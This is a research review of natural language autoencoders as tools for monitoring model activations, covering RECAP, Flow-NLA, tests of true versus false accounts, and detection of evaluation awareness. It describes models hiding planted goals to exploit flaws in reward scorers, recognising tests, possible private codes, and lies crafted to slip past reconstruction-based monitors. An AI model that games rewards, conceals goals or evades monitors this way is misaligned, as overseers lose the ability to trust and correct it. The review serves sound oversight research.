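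The remedy that worked, RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen facts readable. During training, simple linear predictors try to read these facts from the activation, and the target model learns to make them succeed as well as to predict text. If L_text is the usual loss for predicting text, L_facts is the predictors' loss and w is a weight, the model minimises

L_text + w · L_facts.

Afterwards, Dingeto tests the model with new probes, in case it has adapted to the particular predictors used in training.

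With the artificial stories, new probes could read all the chosen facts, and new verbalisers' descriptions of them were almost always correct. No private codes emerged in any of the five runs. The results were weaker with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. Probes could detect whether any of 64 chosen words had occurred in the recent text, with almost no harm to the model's predictions. But only about 45% of the words in a new verbaliser's output were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP.

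However, a probe can check the verbaliser's claims. On Pythia-160M, it ranked a random true claim above a random false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto then simulated an adversary who replaces a true word with the false word that harms the reconstruction score least. This reduced the average penalty for a lie from 0.173 to 0.022, making the reconstruction score nearly useless for detecting these lies. The probe still ranked true words above them 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

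An earlier version of this check shows why its results need careful interpretation. When tested on the stories with an ordinary target model, the probe flagged 27 of 733 false claims about content that the activation could hold, and every flag was correct. Dingeto calls this monitor sound. In interactive-proof terms, however, its soundness error is 96% if users accept every claim it doesn't flag.

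RECAP makes only the chosen content easier for the probe to read. For words outside the list of 64, the probe worked no better than on the ordinary model. Most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. A fact can also be readable from the activations without having much effect on what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

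### A different score for the reconstruction

Changing the reward does not alter the target model. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) first measured how the usual reward affects explanations. They used a language model to split each explanation into claims and compare them with the source text. In four released autoencoders, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet a judge given only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

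One source text gave the real name behind a stage name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation showed that the text was stating someone's full name, but it gave the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The explanation is enough to predict what kind of text comes next, but it would mislead a reader looking for the name.

When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects in the explanations increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims with their own autoencoders, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count such claims. Neither study found that better reconstruction makes explanations more accurate.

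Lek and colleagues also identified information that can't increase the usual reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and an explanation narrows this to east or west. The average of those two directions is zero, just like the average of all four. A reconstructor that must give a single answer therefore has the same expected error with the explanation as without it.

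Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and measures how well the explanation helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the explanation now rules out north and leaves east. Averaged over many noise levels, this reward is higher for explanations that narrow down the possibilities.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: ordinary reward | Flow-NLA | Correct continuation chosen: ordinary reward | Flow-NLA |
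|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful and contained fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The new reward doesn't directly require the explanations to be true either. The measure of unsupported claims compares them only with the source text, so a correct statement that the model is planning to rhyme with "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the word hadn't appeared yet.

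### The right activation, the wrong account

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates two tasks that an explanation might help with. Identification means working out which activation a text describes, and discrimination means deciding which of two competing descriptions of one activation is correct. Anyone overseeing a model needs discrimination, but training rewards only identification because it never compares two accounts of one activation.

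The experiment used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations. Denamganaï scored each account by having the reconstructor turn it into an activation and comparing the result with the real one. This scoring method favours the autoencoder because a human monitor cannot see the real activation and did not train alongside the verbaliser.

The explanation of each conversation's activation was compared with eight explanations from other conversations, and the original won all 320 comparisons across all conversations. A harder test compared the original with versions that differed from it in a single claim. In a conversation about trademark compliance, for example, the altered version replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, the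 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is not clearly better than chance.

Replacing one word has little effect on the score because it moves the reconstruction mostly in directions that are neither toward nor away from the real activation. The reconstruction is already about 22 degrees from the activation. Replacing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, but a false claim increases the error by only 0.06 degrees on average, which lowers the cosine similarity by about 0.0004. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim increases the error by 1.78 degrees, thirty times as much, so the score is more sensitive to rewording a true account than to making it false.

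Denamganaï tested whether a private dialect could be responsible by having another language model rewrite the explanations without changing their meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards another conversation's account, but about 5% of rewrites moved it more than a quarter of the way, and these can't be identified from the text.

The 60.2% figure may understate how well the reconstructor can identify a true claim, because Denamganaï treats the verbaliser's original explanation as true and checks only that the replacement is absent from the conversation. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims in the released explanations for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was false, the experiment compared two false claims, and even a perfect verifier would have no basis for preferring the original. A cleaner test would use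 only pairs in which the original claim is known to be true.

### No record of what the model knows

The conversation shows whether a user asked about trademarks, but not what the model was planning or whether it had recognised a test. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, meaning how to get a true report of what a model knows when nobody can observe that knowledge. Denamganaï avoids the problem by testing only claims about the conversation, which leaves out the claims that matter most for oversight. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* likewise calls explanations implausible rather than false, because an odd description could in principle be right about the model's computation.

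*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) divides descriptions into parts that identify an activation and parts that characterise what it does. For example, a description might say that an activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it reflects the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the activation, and the second characterises it. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the reconstruction score stays the same when the second part says instead that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

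They acknowledge that this is a limiting case. In practice, words about a state's role can change the reconstruction, as changing "rabbit" to "mouse" did. But the score then depends on how the words change the reconstruction, not on whether they are true.

In an intervention, researchers change a model's internal state and observe what the model does. In one study, a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as they had predicted. The prediction would probably have failed if the feature had not played the role they attributed to it.

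Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to check claims about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They took 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description of the activations at those positions referred to a test. By this measure, 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts were aware, as were more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten evaluations, the model never wrote that it was being tested. The measure rose when the researchers pushed the activations towards awareness and fell when they pushed them away from it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

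These results are good evidence that the descriptions respond to some difference between tests and normal use. Šekrst and Geld argue that this difference could be the artificial style of the prompts or a familiar benchmark format, and that the results don't establish that the model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend confirming the descriptions by other methods. Šekrst and Geld say this works for ordinary behaviour but not for hidden goals and strategic deception, where no independent record exists.

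They propose that developers report identifying claims separately from characterising claims, and test a sample of the characterising claims by intervention. Developers should also publish the error rate for claims that people can check, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims they can't. For the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, that error rate would give readers little reason to believe any single unconfirmed statement about the model's plans.

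Researchers can make up for the missing record by creating the internal state themselves. Denamganaï suggests altering a model's activations while leaving the conversation unchanged. A monitor that reads only the conversation could do no better than guess which state the model was in, so a monitor that did better would have to be using information from the activations. Researchers would still need to confirm that the alteration produced the intended state.

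Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model with a planted goal. It had learned to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI outputs, and to hide this. AI investigators with access to the text descriptions could identify the goal without seeing the training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. But the result depended on which layer the descriptions came from. Descriptions from later layers mentioned some of the model's odd habits but never the scoring systems behind them. An investigator who read only those might have concluded that the habits had no common cause.

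The computation needed to produce descriptions also limits what a monitor can notice. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation, so describing every position becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand positions. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the 50 sampled descriptions revealed awareness of the test less often than the model's own written reasoning did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using this measure of test awareness to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested. They plan to include such checks in future audits of models before release, and they see the method as a complement to existing ways of studying a model's internals.
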